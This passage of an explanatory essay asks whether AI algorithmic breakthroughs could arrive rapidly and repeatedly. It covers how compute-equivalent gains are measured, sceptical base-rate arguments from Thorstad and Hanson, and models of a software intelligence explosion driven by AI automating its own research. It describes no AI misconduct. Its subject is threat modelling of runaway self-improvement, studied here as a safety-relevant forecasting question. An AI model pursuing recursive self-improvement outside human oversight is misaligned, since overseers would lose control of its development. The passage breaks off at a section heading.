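# Whether algorithmic breakthroughs could come rapidly and repeatedly: the historical record and the physical and economic limits

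## What counts as an algorithmic breakthrough and how its size is measured

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is improvement in the methods developers use to train AI systems, as distinct from growth in the hardware that runs those methods. Both have made systems more capable. More hardware requires factories, power stations and a great deal of money, while a better method requires an idea and enough experiments to check it, after which anyone who knows the idea can use it. Some forecasts of very fast AI progress rest on this difference, because AI could improve much faster than anyone can build chips if valuable ideas arrived one after another within months or a few years.

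The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on general-purpose AI, describes a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely AI is to soon progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median answer of 20%, while superforecasters, who are generalists with good records at prediction, put it at 8%. A useful debate about these odds needs definitions, because people use "breakthrough" for anything from a modest saving to a new kind of AI.

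### What a better algorithm saves

An algorithm is an exact procedure for getting from an input to a result. Two algorithms can produce the same result in very different numbers of steps. Someone looking for a name in a sorted list of a million names can read down from the top, which takes half a million comparisons on average. Without reading any faster, they can instead check the middle name, discard the half of the list that cannot contain the one they want, and repeat, which takes about twenty comparisons.

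AI developers use algorithms to train models, which are, roughly, very large sets of adjustable numbers called parameters. The training program repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts the parameters to shrink the error. Researchers count the arithmetic this takes, called training compute, in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters times the number of data points. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, also uses it. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

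"Algorithm" here has the broad meaning used in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which includes the design of the network, the rule for adjusting its parameters, and the way a developer splits the budget between a bigger model and more data. A better algorithm reaches the same result with less computation. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), the classic measurement, used the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, as a fixed target. By 2019, newer networks could reach that accuracy with 44 times less training computation.

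### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Most improvements don't come with such a convenient target. One method raises scores on a mathematics test, another on a reading test, and five percentage points on one may be worth far more than five on the other. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such improvements into a common currency, training computation. Their procedure goes like this:

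1. Train a model the old way with an amount of computation C, and record its performance.
2. Do the same with the new method added, still with C, and record the better performance.
3. Estimate how much computation, C′, the old way would need to match that better performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The quotient is the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer could cut training computation by using the new method without losing performance.

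Suppose a developer can use 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model, and the old method would need 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match what a new method achieves with that amount. The compute-equivalent gain is 5. The developer can match the old method's 10²⁵ FLOP result with only 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or use the full 10²⁵ FLOP to train a better model. In the second case, the developer's effective compute is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the physical training compute multiplied by the accumulated compute-equivalent gain. If the developer doubles the physical compute next year and finds another method worth 2×, the accumulated gain is 10 and effective compute is 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is twenty times the starting point, and hardware supplied only a factor of two. Effective compute has to be measured from a starting date. *GATE* sets one physical FLOP equal to one effective FLOP in 2025.

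Software progress is the yearly fall in the training computation needed to reach a fixed capability, due to better algorithms and better data. Many people call this "algorithmic progress", but Anson Ho, in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), considers that a bit of a misnomer because better training data may account for much of it. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), published estimates of the rate range from 3× to 60× a year.

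An algorithmic breakthrough is a single new method that cuts the computation needed for a given result by a large factor, or that makes a new result possible. From here on, "large" means at least threefold unless stated otherwise.

### Amodei's ladder

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, estimated the size of individual gains in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. He wrote that every frontier company regularly discovers what he calls compute multipliers, which are frequently small (about 1.2×), sometimes medium-sized (about 2×) and once in a while very large (about 10×). He guessed that this kind of progress was running at about 4× a year.

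If gains multiply, a year of 4× progress could come from one method worth 4×, two methods worth 2× each, or about eight methods worth 1.2× each. The yearly total is about the same in all three cases, but only the first includes a breakthrough. A fast yearly rate is therefore not evidence by itself that breakthroughs are frequent.

V3, the model that prompted Amodei's essay, is a good example. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released it, and it came close to leading American models but cost far less to train. Amodei granted that DeepSeek's engineers had made real innovations, but denied that the model was a unique breakthrough. Costs were falling about 4× a year, and he estimated that V3 was about 2× behind the American models on the scaling curve, so a training cost eight times lower than theirs a year earlier would have been on trend. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for export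 controls on chips, so his reading of DeepSeek is not neutral. The arithmetic still holds, and an eightfold drop in training cost over a year can look like a leap to people who had not been watching the trend.

The ladder is thin as evidence. It comes from one executive and contains no counts, only "frequently", "sometimes" and "every once in a while". It also isn't quite a ladder of compute-equivalent gains. Amodei explains a 2× multiplier in dollars, as getting for $5 million what used to cost $10 million, and he remarks that new generations of hardware have the same effect. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay on language models, raises a suspicion of double-counting on this point. Imagine that a company buys more chips, that the larger cluster is harder to keep busy, and that utilisation falls from 60% to 40% until engineers bring it back to 60%. One could book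 the repair as a 1.5× algorithmic gain. But anyone who also counts the new chips at full value has then counted the same improvement twice. The essay's author, who admits to having no experience of training language models, also finds it incredible that 4× a year could have held for seven years, which would come to about 16,000×. (Amodei did not claim that it had. He thought the rate had probably sped up since 2020, when his team had put it at about 1.7×.)

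### One jump, a cluster, and a sustained rate

People often conflate three claims in this debate: that one large jump can happen, that several can happen close together, and that a fast rate of progress can last for years.

Few people dispute that one large jump can happen. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning" model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg (2025) estimated that the ordinary model GPT-4o would have needed about 10× the training computation to match o1 and related models on mathematics and science tests. That was their central estimate, and the range ran from 1× to 100×.

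Clusters of breakthroughs can occur by chance, so they need less explanation than they might seem to. If breakthroughs came independently at an average of one a year, about 8% of years would have three or more, and a decade would probably include at least one such year. The chance of three such years in a row, though, would be about one in 2,000. A single crowded year is therefore little evidence about the years after it.

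A sustained fast rate, as Amodei's ladder makes plain, may involve no breakthroughs at all.

The working standard for "rapid and repeated" breakthroughs is three or more gains of at least threefold each within a year, continued for several years. If the gains multiply fully, breakthroughs alone would produce an improvement of at least 27× a year, or nearly 20,000× after three years. That is close to the 22,000× efficiency gain in language-model training over the whole period from 2012 to 2023, according to an earlier estimate that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain.

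| Size of each gain | Gains needed for 4× in a year | Gains needed for 27× in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 7.6 | 18.1 |
| 2× | 2 | 4.8 |
| 3× | 1.3 | 3 |
| 10× | 0.6 | 1.4 |

Even a yearly rate of 27× would not show that anyone had met the standard, because it lies inside the range of published estimates and eighteen small steps could produce it. Slow progress is more informative. If the field improves 4× in a year, three threefold breakthroughs are unlikely to have taken full effect in that year, though overlap between gains makes this less than certain. When Gundlach and colleagues combined a series of improvements that should have multiplied to 21.7×, they measured 7.9×. Three threefold gains that overlapped to the same degree would come to roughly 9× instead of 27×.

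The threefold threshold is a judgement call. It is much lower than the threshold for a discontinuity, which is a jump equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. If efficiency improves 4× a year, a threefold gain equals less than ten months of progress.

### Why the count moves

By Amodei's account, leading AI companies have breakthroughs all the time if the threshold is a 1.2× gain, but only once in a while if it is 10×. A 3× threshold falls between the gains he calls medium-sized and very large, and nobody has published a count of gains in that range. Public measurements suggest that this threshold would exclude most advances, since most of the individual changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested on small language models gave gains of less than 2×.

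Whether a result qualifies as a breakthrough also depends on what counts as one method. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that three standard techniques together yielded about 3.5× on a small model. The package would qualify if it were treated as one method, though perhaps none of the techniques would qualify individually. The definition above requires a single method, so it excludes packages.

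The measured size of a gain also depends on the baseline and the amount of computation used. Hernandez and Brown note that their 44× would have been 30× if AlexNet's developers had stopped training somewhat earlier, at 62 passes through the data, because a wasteful baseline inflates later gains. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as a function of computation, because for some methods, called scale-dependent innovations, it grows as developers use more. Their main case is the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, which displaced an older design called the LSTM. On Ho's reading of their results, the transformer's advantage was 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. With a threshold of 10×, the transformer would count as a breakthrough only at the larger scale.

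The choice of test can affect the measured size of a breakthrough more than any of this. OpenAI made InstructGPT by further training a language model on human demonstrations and preferences. Davidson and colleagues estimated that this training gave a gain of more than 3,900× for following instructions, more than 130× on some other language tests, and none on many others. The 3,900× figure is therefore almost meaningless without the name of the test.

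Some improvements do not show up in this measure. Multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, reduces the memory that a language model needs. Josephson gives its training gain as 1×, or none, yet *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* credits it with making it practical for models to handle long texts. The same essay separates out changes that are not really quantifiable as efficiency, including training from human feedback, long reasoning before an answer, and the handling of images as well as text. FlashAttention is a borderline case. It performs a mathematically equivalent calculation in a way that suits the hardware better, and it apparently made some training setups three times faster. That just meets the threshold if gains are measured in training time, but not if they are measured in FLOP, since it saves almost none.

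Catalogues therefore differ, and the recent history of language models can defensibly be described as dozens of innovations or as two. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations behind the pretraining (the first and usually longest stage of training) of two openly documented model families, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He deliberately included improvements in hardware use and in the length of text a model can handle, and he did not assign gains to the innovations. Gundlach and colleagues instead studied the sources of efficiency gains, and attributed 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes.

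New capabilities are the hardest breakthroughs to measure. Amodei describes reasoning training as a shift of paradigm, a new thing to scale up, and lists it separately from the multipliers. Ho and Berg convert it into a gain of about 10×, which lets it be counted with the others, but they point out that a very large gain can imply a training run that nobody could carry out, because there isn't enough text in the world for it. A rough conversion is still better than none for counting the large gains in a given year. A new capability that nobody has converted can still count as a breakthrough, because the definition includes new results, but without a factor it cannot count towards the three threefold gains.

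## The case that rapid repeated breakthroughs are unlikely

Someone can accept that AI software improves several-fold a year and still doubt that three or more large breakthroughs will arrive every year for several years. The doubt comes mainly from history, in which technologies have usually improved in small steps. A forecaster needs a reason to expect AI to start behaving differently.

### The argument from base rates

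A base rate is how often something happens across comparable cases, before anyone looks at the details of the case at hand. Written out, the sceptical argument runs:

1. Large jumps in technology have been rare, and runs of them rarer still.
2. Nothing known about AI makes the next few years an exception.
3. Without a reason to expect an exception, a forecast should start at the base rate, and only strong evidence should move it far.
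4. A run of large breakthroughs in the next few years is therefore unlikely, and anyone who predicts one needs strong evidence.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, where an extraordinary claim is one he considers improbable before seeing the evidence. Suppose that, based on the historical record, a run of breakthroughs has a 1% chance. Evidence that is ten times as likely to appear if a run is coming as if it isn't would raise that chance to about 9%. Raising it to 50% would take evidence that is 99 times as likely. One impressive new model is much weaker evidence than that, because impressive models also appear in years without a run of breakthroughs.

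In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson estimates a chance of much less than 1% that one AI system grows far more powerful, its goals change radically along the way, and its owners fail to notice. In his view, very lumpy advances (those that come in large jumps) are rare, as are technologies that improve abilities broadly and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long, so a technology with all three properties should be rarer still. His estimate doesn't apply to a run of breakthroughs, which requires lumpy advances but not secrecy or a change of goals.

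### Many small gains

In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?*, a 2018 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson explained why he expects few large jumps. He wrote that research clearly finds that most of the value of innovation usually comes from many small innovations, and that computer science had so far fit this pattern. He allowed for exceptions such as nuclear weapons and the origin of humans.

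Hanson was arguing with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who had offered the Go program AlphaGo Zero as evidence for sudden leaps because it played better without any human knowledge of the game. Hanson replied that one big research gain shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how large such gains generally are, just as one big earthquake shouldn't much change estimates of earthquake size, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. He also proposed a test based on citation counts, which in most disciplines follow nearly the same curve once each is divided by its field's average. If machine learning advances in unusually big steps, a few of its papers should collect an unusually large share of citations. Hanson expected machine learning to follow the same curve as other fields, but he reported no data on it. He later noticed that citations might track only a paper's rank within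 its field, in which case the curve would look the same however uneven the field's progress was.

A reader of the post objected by citing the first nuclear bomb. Many small improvements added nothing to the explosive yield, which then went from zero to 22 kilotons. The objection is a good one for new capabilities, since a series of minor advances can produce a result that nobody could get before. It is weaker for efficiency gains, because each saving is visible as soon as it is made.

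Hanson's main concern was whether one team could leap far ahead of the others. He expects rapid change once AI can replace most human workers. If he is right that most gains are small, a run of threefold breakthroughs is unlikely, but enough small gains could still add up to very fast progress within a year.

### Thorstad's four obstacles

Thorstad argues against the singularity hypothesis, which is much more dramatic than a few years of frequent breakthroughs. He defines it as the claim that self-improving AI will go through a sustained period of accelerating growth in general intelligence, until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but questions whether that growth would follow. Apart from the burden of proof, he gives four reasons for doubt.

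One argument is that research is like fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy discoveries are made first, and later ones take longer. AI researchers might work faster, but they would still find each discovery harder than the last, because the difficulty lies in the problem and not in who is working on it. One estimate is that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. If the argument is sound, each new gain takes more research than the last, and a fixed research effort produces breakthroughs at a falling rate.

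Diminishing returns may not slow progress if research effort keeps growing. Commenting on Riley Harris's (2024) summary of the paper, the researcher Jaime Sevilla objected that standard models of economic growth assume strongly diminishing returns to innovation and still predict hyperbolic growth, which accelerates towards infinity at a finite date. The models predict this if AI can take over most useful work and the economy can turn its output into more AI workers. Thorstad replied that diminishing returns were one of his five reasons for scepticism and that he had never called them decisive. He said a defender could always outweigh them with stronger growth assumptions, but would need a good argument for those assumptions.

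As ideas get harder to find, progress can still speed up or slow down, depending on how fast the returns to research diminish. The usual measure is r, the number of doublings in software efficiency that researchers get from one doubling of cumulative research effort. In a simple case, AI does all the research and every doubling of efficiency doubles the research workforce. If r is 1.25, each doubling of efficiency takes about 74% more work than the last, but twice as many workers finish it in 13% less time. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 138% more work and 19% more time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reaches a similar result in a fuller model, where an explosion occurs if and only if the relevant returns exceed 1.

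Toby Walsh, a computer scientist, described a much harsher case in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). If each generation of an AI system gains only half as much as the one before, its intelligence can keep rising forever, from 100 to 150 to 175 and so on, without passing 200. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) states that, in general, growth reaches a true singularity only if the gains add up without limit while the times between them add up to a finite total. A few years of rapid breakthroughs require neither condition, so proving a singularity impossible would not rule them out.

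Thorstad next argues that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. In his example, a research project takes 100 days, ten of which nobody can shorten. Even if AI cuts the other ninety to nothing, the project is only ten times faster. But this shows only that the speed-up has a ceiling, which needn't be low. If researchers now find one threefold gain every three years, working ten times faster would give them more than three a year, which meets the working standard for rapid and repeated breakthroughs.

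Two commenters under Harris's summary went further. RobertM argued that intelligent search finds ways around bottlenecks, and that the same argument would have ruled out superhuman play at chess and Go, which bottlenecks did not prevent. calebp pointed out that a developer short of data can look for algorithms that need less of it, or use computation to produce more. Substitution of this kind surely weakens some bottlenecks. The chess example is weaker, because it shows that developers eventually got past the obstacles but gives little indication of how long the obstacles held them up.

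The physical constraints in the paper are limits on chips, which include heat, the cost of factories, and transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. Thorstad expects any path to better AI to meet such limits eventually. If so, growth must slow, but the argument doesn't establish when. It also applies to algorithms only indirectly, because a method that halves the computation for a training run doesn't need smaller transistors, though testing it does require chips.

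The last obstacle Thorstad describes is the weak link between computing power and intelligence. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computation brought at best linear gains in performance. Between 1972 and 2022 the number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold, and he doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. However, whether gains are linear depends on how performance is measured. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo scale, on which every extra 400 points multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten, so those odds grow exponentially when the rating rises steadily.

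If the obstacle is real, each breakthrough would improve models less, but breakthroughs could still come often. Even three threefold gains in one year might make models only moderately better.

### Who has to show what

Thorstad defends the premise that nothing makes AI an exception by answering the two best-known arguments against it. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers produce proportionately more intelligent systems. He compared Alan Turing, whose work led to the computer, with an average person, whose work led to nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation, from a time when easy discoveries in computing still remained. Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, supposed that computer systems had doubled in capacity every eighteen months under roughly constant effort. According to Thorstad, the research effort behind chips had in fact grown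 enormously.

Bostrom also suggested that a single clever software insight might produce superintelligence. Thorstad replies briefly that this is possible, but that Bostrom has given no evidence that it is likely. This is the closest he comes to discussing algorithmic breakthroughs specifically. In a footnote, he treats a series of sharp leaps in much the same way. In the comments on Nicholas Kruus's summary of the paper, a reply apparently by Thorstad adds that positing a few leaps would remove the need for sustained growth, but would be harder to defend and would abandon the appeal to recursive self-improvement on which the hypothesis traditionally rests.

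Thorstad's case against a run of breakthroughs is largely a demand for evidence. He became more careful over time, calling the growth assumptions "implausible" in the abstract of his 2022 working paper and "undersupported" in the published version. RobertM complained that no counterargument seemed likely to satisfy Thorstad, and asked what evidence would convince him, short of the event itself. Hanson at least said that two big lumps in a row or unusually lumpy citations would move him.

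In *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson answer the philosophical critics. They argue that a weak version of the hypothesis has better arguments behind it than a strong one, faces less compelling objections, and is nearly as worrying for safety. According to the abstract of a talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but it is credible that self-improvement could change AI capabilities in safety-relevant ways within a short time. Thorstad himself says that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". A few years of rapid breakthroughs might be within that range.

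### Ho's 15%

Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, said in February 2026 that he leans towards thinking progress would not "accelerate like crazy" once AI automates AI research, because he expects strong compute bottlenecks. Much of the measured progress in algorithms may have come from a few innovations whose benefits depend on scale. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips could invent more of these and still be unable to get most of the benefit, which comes only with larger training runs.

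Ho thinks researchers might get around this bottleneck by finding methods that scale exceptionally well, or many methods that help at any scale. He suspects that both are hard to find, since otherwise somebody would have found them already. This is also a base-rate argument, and he acknowledges that a data centre full of geniuses might succeed where today's researchers have not. The bottleneck may also matter less for progress from better training data, though he doesn't know how far better data alone could go.

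He thinks the answer is probably no, but he still gives about a 15% chance to "5 orders of magnitude of software progress in a year", which is a factor of 100,000. His best guess for the present rate is about 10× a year, so this would be five years of progress in one. Threefold breakthroughs alone could produce it only if ten or eleven came in that year. A 15% chance is high for such an extreme outcome, but it isn't the probability of a run of breakthroughs, because it assumes that AI research has been automated, and software progress includes better data and small improvements.

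### Comparable to what?

The base-rate argument is weakest in its choice of comparable cases. Hanson's small gains are the natural comparison if AI research is one more field of technology, but automating research would change how people innovate. *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* (2022), another of Hanson's posts, counts at least four past changes of that kind, all enormous: natural selection, human culture, farming and industry. Farming societies doubled their economies roughly every thousand years, and industrial ones every fifteen. Hanson expects at least one more such change within about 150 years, after which the economy would double in weeks or months.

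Hanson's two records therefore support opposite conclusions. Even the second gives little reason to expect a change in any particular short period. If the next change is equally likely to come at any time in 150 years, the chance that it falls in a given three-year period is 2%. Hanson also notes that writing and electronic computing seemed like plausible causes of such a change but did not alter the growth rate at the time.

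Commenters have proposed the world economy as the comparison. One, writing under Kruus's summary, cited work suggesting that long-run economic growth has been hyperbolic, so further acceleration would continue an old pattern and wouldn't be extraordinary. Under Harris's summary, Thorstad called it deeply misleading to describe accelerating growth as the historical norm. He argued that the economy has moved from slower to faster modes of growth, but that none of those modes was itself accelerating. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that this sounded very similar to saying that growth had accelerated over time.

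Past research was also limited because nobody could manufacture researchers, a limit that automated research might not have. Matt Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* illustrates the difference with a toy model in which each step of technological progress needs twice as many inventors as the last. The model's human population grows by 0.7% a year, so doubling the number of human inventors takes about a century. Robot inventors can be built, and each step lets the economy build ten times as many. Because the workforce grows tenfold while the difficulty only doubles, each step takes a fifth as long as the one before.

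Clancy's robots only help if a copy of a researcher is worth about as much as another researcher. In a discussion of *Rebooting the Singularity*, a critic disputed this, objecting that human colleagues bring different ideas and training, while copies of one AI are identical. The reply was a thought experiment about duplicating Ava, a talented machine-learning researcher. Copies of Ava could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to settle for ever weaker candidates. The critic accepted that a couple of extra Avas would help roughly in proportion, but thought a large company staffed entirely by Avas would share all of her blind spots. If the critic is right, research effort grows more slowly than the number of copies, and the record of human research is a better guide to automated research than the toy model implies.

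## The case that automated research or a new paradigm could produce them

A base rate of breakthroughs per year assumes a certain amount of research per year. Through most of computing's history, that amount grew slowly. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), employment in American programming jobs rose about twelvefold between 1970 and 2014, or roughly 6% a year. If AI systems could do the research themselves, the amount of research might grow a hundredfold within a few years, and past breakthrough rates would be a poor guide to future ones.

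Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a separate argument that doesn't depend on an increase in research effort. He accepts that breakthroughs are rare, but thinks one could introduce a new kind of AI that researchers would very quickly bring close to its best possible efficiency.

### More research than history ever had

In their report for Forethought, a research organisation, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what would happen if AI could do every task in AI research while the stock of chips stayed the same. If progress then kept accelerating, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. They hold the stock of chips fixed to find out whether software alone could sustain the acceleration. In reality companies would probably keep buying chips, which would speed up progress further.

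Their argument starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a company with enough chips to train a model can then use them to run a great many copies. In early 2025 they estimated that a company could run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of a leading model, each writing about ten words a second. They expected many millions within a few years, because models were getting larger. Perhaps hundreds of thousands of people were then doing some kind of research on AI software, but the vast majority weren't working on the most advanced systems. An automated workforce could therefore be far larger than the human one it replaced.

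One copy might not do as much work as one researcher, though. The first systems able to do the whole job might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson treat this mainly as a delay, since better software would keep reducing the compute needed for each unit of thought. They roughly estimate that the time AI software takes to double in efficiency might fall from about six months to a month or two.

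### Whether the acceleration continues

A bigger workforce explains why progress would speed up once. Forethought uses a toy model to show what could happen next. At first, a set of chips runs one AI system, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two systems.

Suppose the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes eighteen. Two systems need three months to write six papers, and four systems need four and a half months to write eighteen, so progress slows down. Now suppose the second doubling takes three papers and the third takes four and a half. The first three doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and if this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Discoveries get harder in both cases. Progress speeds up if the work needed for each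 doubling grows by less than a factor of two, because the workforce doubles each time.

The general version uses r, the doublings in efficiency per doubling of cumulative research effort. Let S be the level of software, measured by how much research AI can do on the fixed stock of chips, and let R be all the research effort so far. Set both to 1 at the start. The definition of r then amounts to

S = R^r

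For S to double, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The second doubling therefore starts from a total of past research that is 2^(1/r) times as large as the first one started from, and it needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research. But AI does all the research, so effort per month is proportional to S, and it is twice as high during the second doubling as at the same stage of the first. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives

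time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

The same ratio applies to every later doubling. The table shows the results for three values of r, assuming the first doubling takes one month.

| r | Work compared with the previous doubling | Time compared with the previous doubling | Growth of S in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38× | 1.19× | about 114× |
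| 1 | 2× | 1× | 4,096× |
| 1.2 | 1.78× | 0.89× | infinite after about nine months |

Software can't become infinitely good, so the formula must fail at some point before the nine months are up. Eth and Davidson call the case in the 0.8 row a "fizzle", but software would still improve about 114-fold in the first year, 8-fold in the second and 4-fold in the third. Because progress starts so fast, this case could be mistaken for an explosion for quite some time.

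S differs from training efficiency, however. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates that a doubling of training efficiency is worth about two doublings of S, because a developer can use it to train a more capable model, not only a cheaper one. On that conversion, a 114-fold rise in S corresponds to about an 11× gain in training efficiency, which is well above the 4× a year that Amodei guessed but short of the 27× that three threefold breakthroughs would produce.

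The formula is also an assumption. Forethought supports it with experience curves, which show the cost of a product falling by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubles. This pattern has held for decades for transistors and solar panels. But the curves describe production rather than research, and Forethought acknowledges that this is one of the more plausible places for a mistake that would overturn its analysis.

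### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate how far and how fast the loop would run. They imagine that AI replaces each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, and that the company buys no more chips. Their simulation then draws four uncertain quantities at random, over and over, from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
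|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of pace from doubling the number of simultaneous researchers | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The median speed-up is only 8×, even though the company has 900 times as much research labour, because researchers working in parallel get in one another's way and their experiments need chips. A standard economic formula, with the authors' median assumptions, gives 5.5× for thinking 30 times as fast and 2.8× for having 30 times as many workers, or about 15× in all. Five AI researchers who answered a survey gave estimates averaging a 10× speed-up of software progress. The authors chose 8× to be cautious.

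The median for r depends much more on judgement. It starts from a measured value of 1.4 for image recognition, and a series of rough adjustments takes it up to 4 and back down to 1.2.

The last input makes the feedback loop much weaker than in the simple formula. Twice as many researchers doubled the pace of progress in that formula, but here, at the median, they raise it by only 23%. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.97 times as long as the one before, compared with 0.89 in the simple formula. If r is 0.8, each takes 1.05 times as long, compared with 1.19. So whether progress speeds up or slows down, it does so more gradually than the simple formula predicts.

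How long progress keeps accelerating depends on how much room for improvement remains. The simulation lowers r by the same amount with each doubling of software, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling, and after that each doubling takes longer than the last. The median ceiling is eleven factors of ten away, which puts the turning point at a gain of roughly 70×. The paper has no strong evidence for this rule and notes that returns could collapse much earlier or hold up until just before the limit.

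In 57% of the runs, the loop compressed at least three years of AI progress into one year or less, and in 18% it compressed at least ten years. It compressed at least three years into four months or less in 41% of the runs, and at least ten years in 12%. "AI progress" here means combined progress from chips and software at recent rates. Each is assumed to have contributed half, so three years of AI progress equal six years of software progress.

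Most of the one-year result comes from the initial speed-up. Fitting six years of software progress into one year requires an average pace six times the recent one. The simulation draws a speed-up above 6× about 60% of the time, so a constant pace without feedback would give almost the same answer as the full model. Ten years of progress requires a pace of 20×, and about 17% of the draws exceed that, close to the simulated 18%. Feedback makes a real difference only over four months, where a constant pace would give about 21% for the smaller amount of progress and 0% for the larger. The 57% therefore depends more on the claim that automation would make software progress several times faster from the outset than on r.

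The paper equates three years of progress with a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute, far more than the 27-fold increase that three threefold breakthroughs in a year would bring. A forecaster who accepts its inputs should therefore expect progress in the first year after full automation to exceed 27×. Sustaining 27× a year for three years would increase effective compute by a little over four orders of magnitude, which is below even the lowest ceiling the paper considers. Whether the pace would last that long depends on how early r falls.

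Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't trust its results beyond one significant figure. It doesn't describe how AI would find improvements. It also assumes that easy improvements will remain when full automation arrives, although earlier, weaker systems may have already found them. A variant in which AI automates research gradually raised the chance of ten years of progress in one to 32%, probably because it also used higher values for r and for the distance to the ceiling. Their one firm upper bound is that progress won't be 30 times faster over a year without a major paradigm shift.

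### Greenblatt's 50%

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has estimated a roughly 50% chance that a "software-only singularity" is feasible. He defines this as software alone raising effective compute more than 500× above trend, which is about five years of algorithmic progress at his estimate of 3–4× a year. The 50% is not the probability of this happening by a particular date, because it leaves open when AI will be able to take over research.

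Greenblatt reached that estimate by asking how much of past progress came from researchers and how much from the growing number of chips they had to experiment with. He guessed that researchers with a tenth of the computation would work about 2.5 times more slowly, which gives labour a weight of 60% and computation 40%. His first calculation contained an error, and when a commenter redid it, the equivalent of r came out at 0.9 if algorithms improve 3.5× a year and 0.99 if they improve 4×, both just below the threshold of 1. Greenblatt accepted the correction, but by then he also thought, like Davidson, that a doubling of training efficiency is worth about two doublings of labour. That change alone raises the 0.9 to 1.8, well above the threshold for an explosion. An even chance seems a fair summary, because one uncertain conversion can put the result on either side of the threshold.

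On another occasion, Greenblatt gave a median estimate of five to six orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress in the first year after full automation. That is hard to reconcile with giving 500× only even odds. It is also roughly the outcome to which Anson Ho gives only a 15% chance.

### Fast progress without breakthroughs

For automation to produce rapid and repeated breakthroughs, AI must be able to do essentially all of AI research, and the extra labour must speed up progress several-fold even though the number of chips for experiments does not multiply. The returns to research must then hold up long enough to keep the pace high. Even these conditions would guarantee only that progress is fast, not that it comes through breakthroughs. Forethought states that its analysis does not depend on discontinuous jumps, and in its model S rises smoothly whether researchers find one large improvement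 or thirty small ones.

If automation sped up research without changing the mixture of large and small gains, large gains would come more often. If people now find one threefold gain every two years, research that runs eight times as fast would find four a year. But a fixed stock of chips could change the mixture because, as Ho points out, scale-dependent innovations deliver their full benefit only in bigger training runs. Forethought also acknowledges that researchers may have been finding the easy improvements at each new scale of hardware. With no new scales to explore, automated researchers might have to rely on small improvements, perhaps thousands of them.

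The report also mentions that if experiments became the bottleneck, AI researchers might move to a new approach that depends less on them. Byrnes expects a new approach too, but he doesn't think finding it requires an automated workforce.

### Two schools

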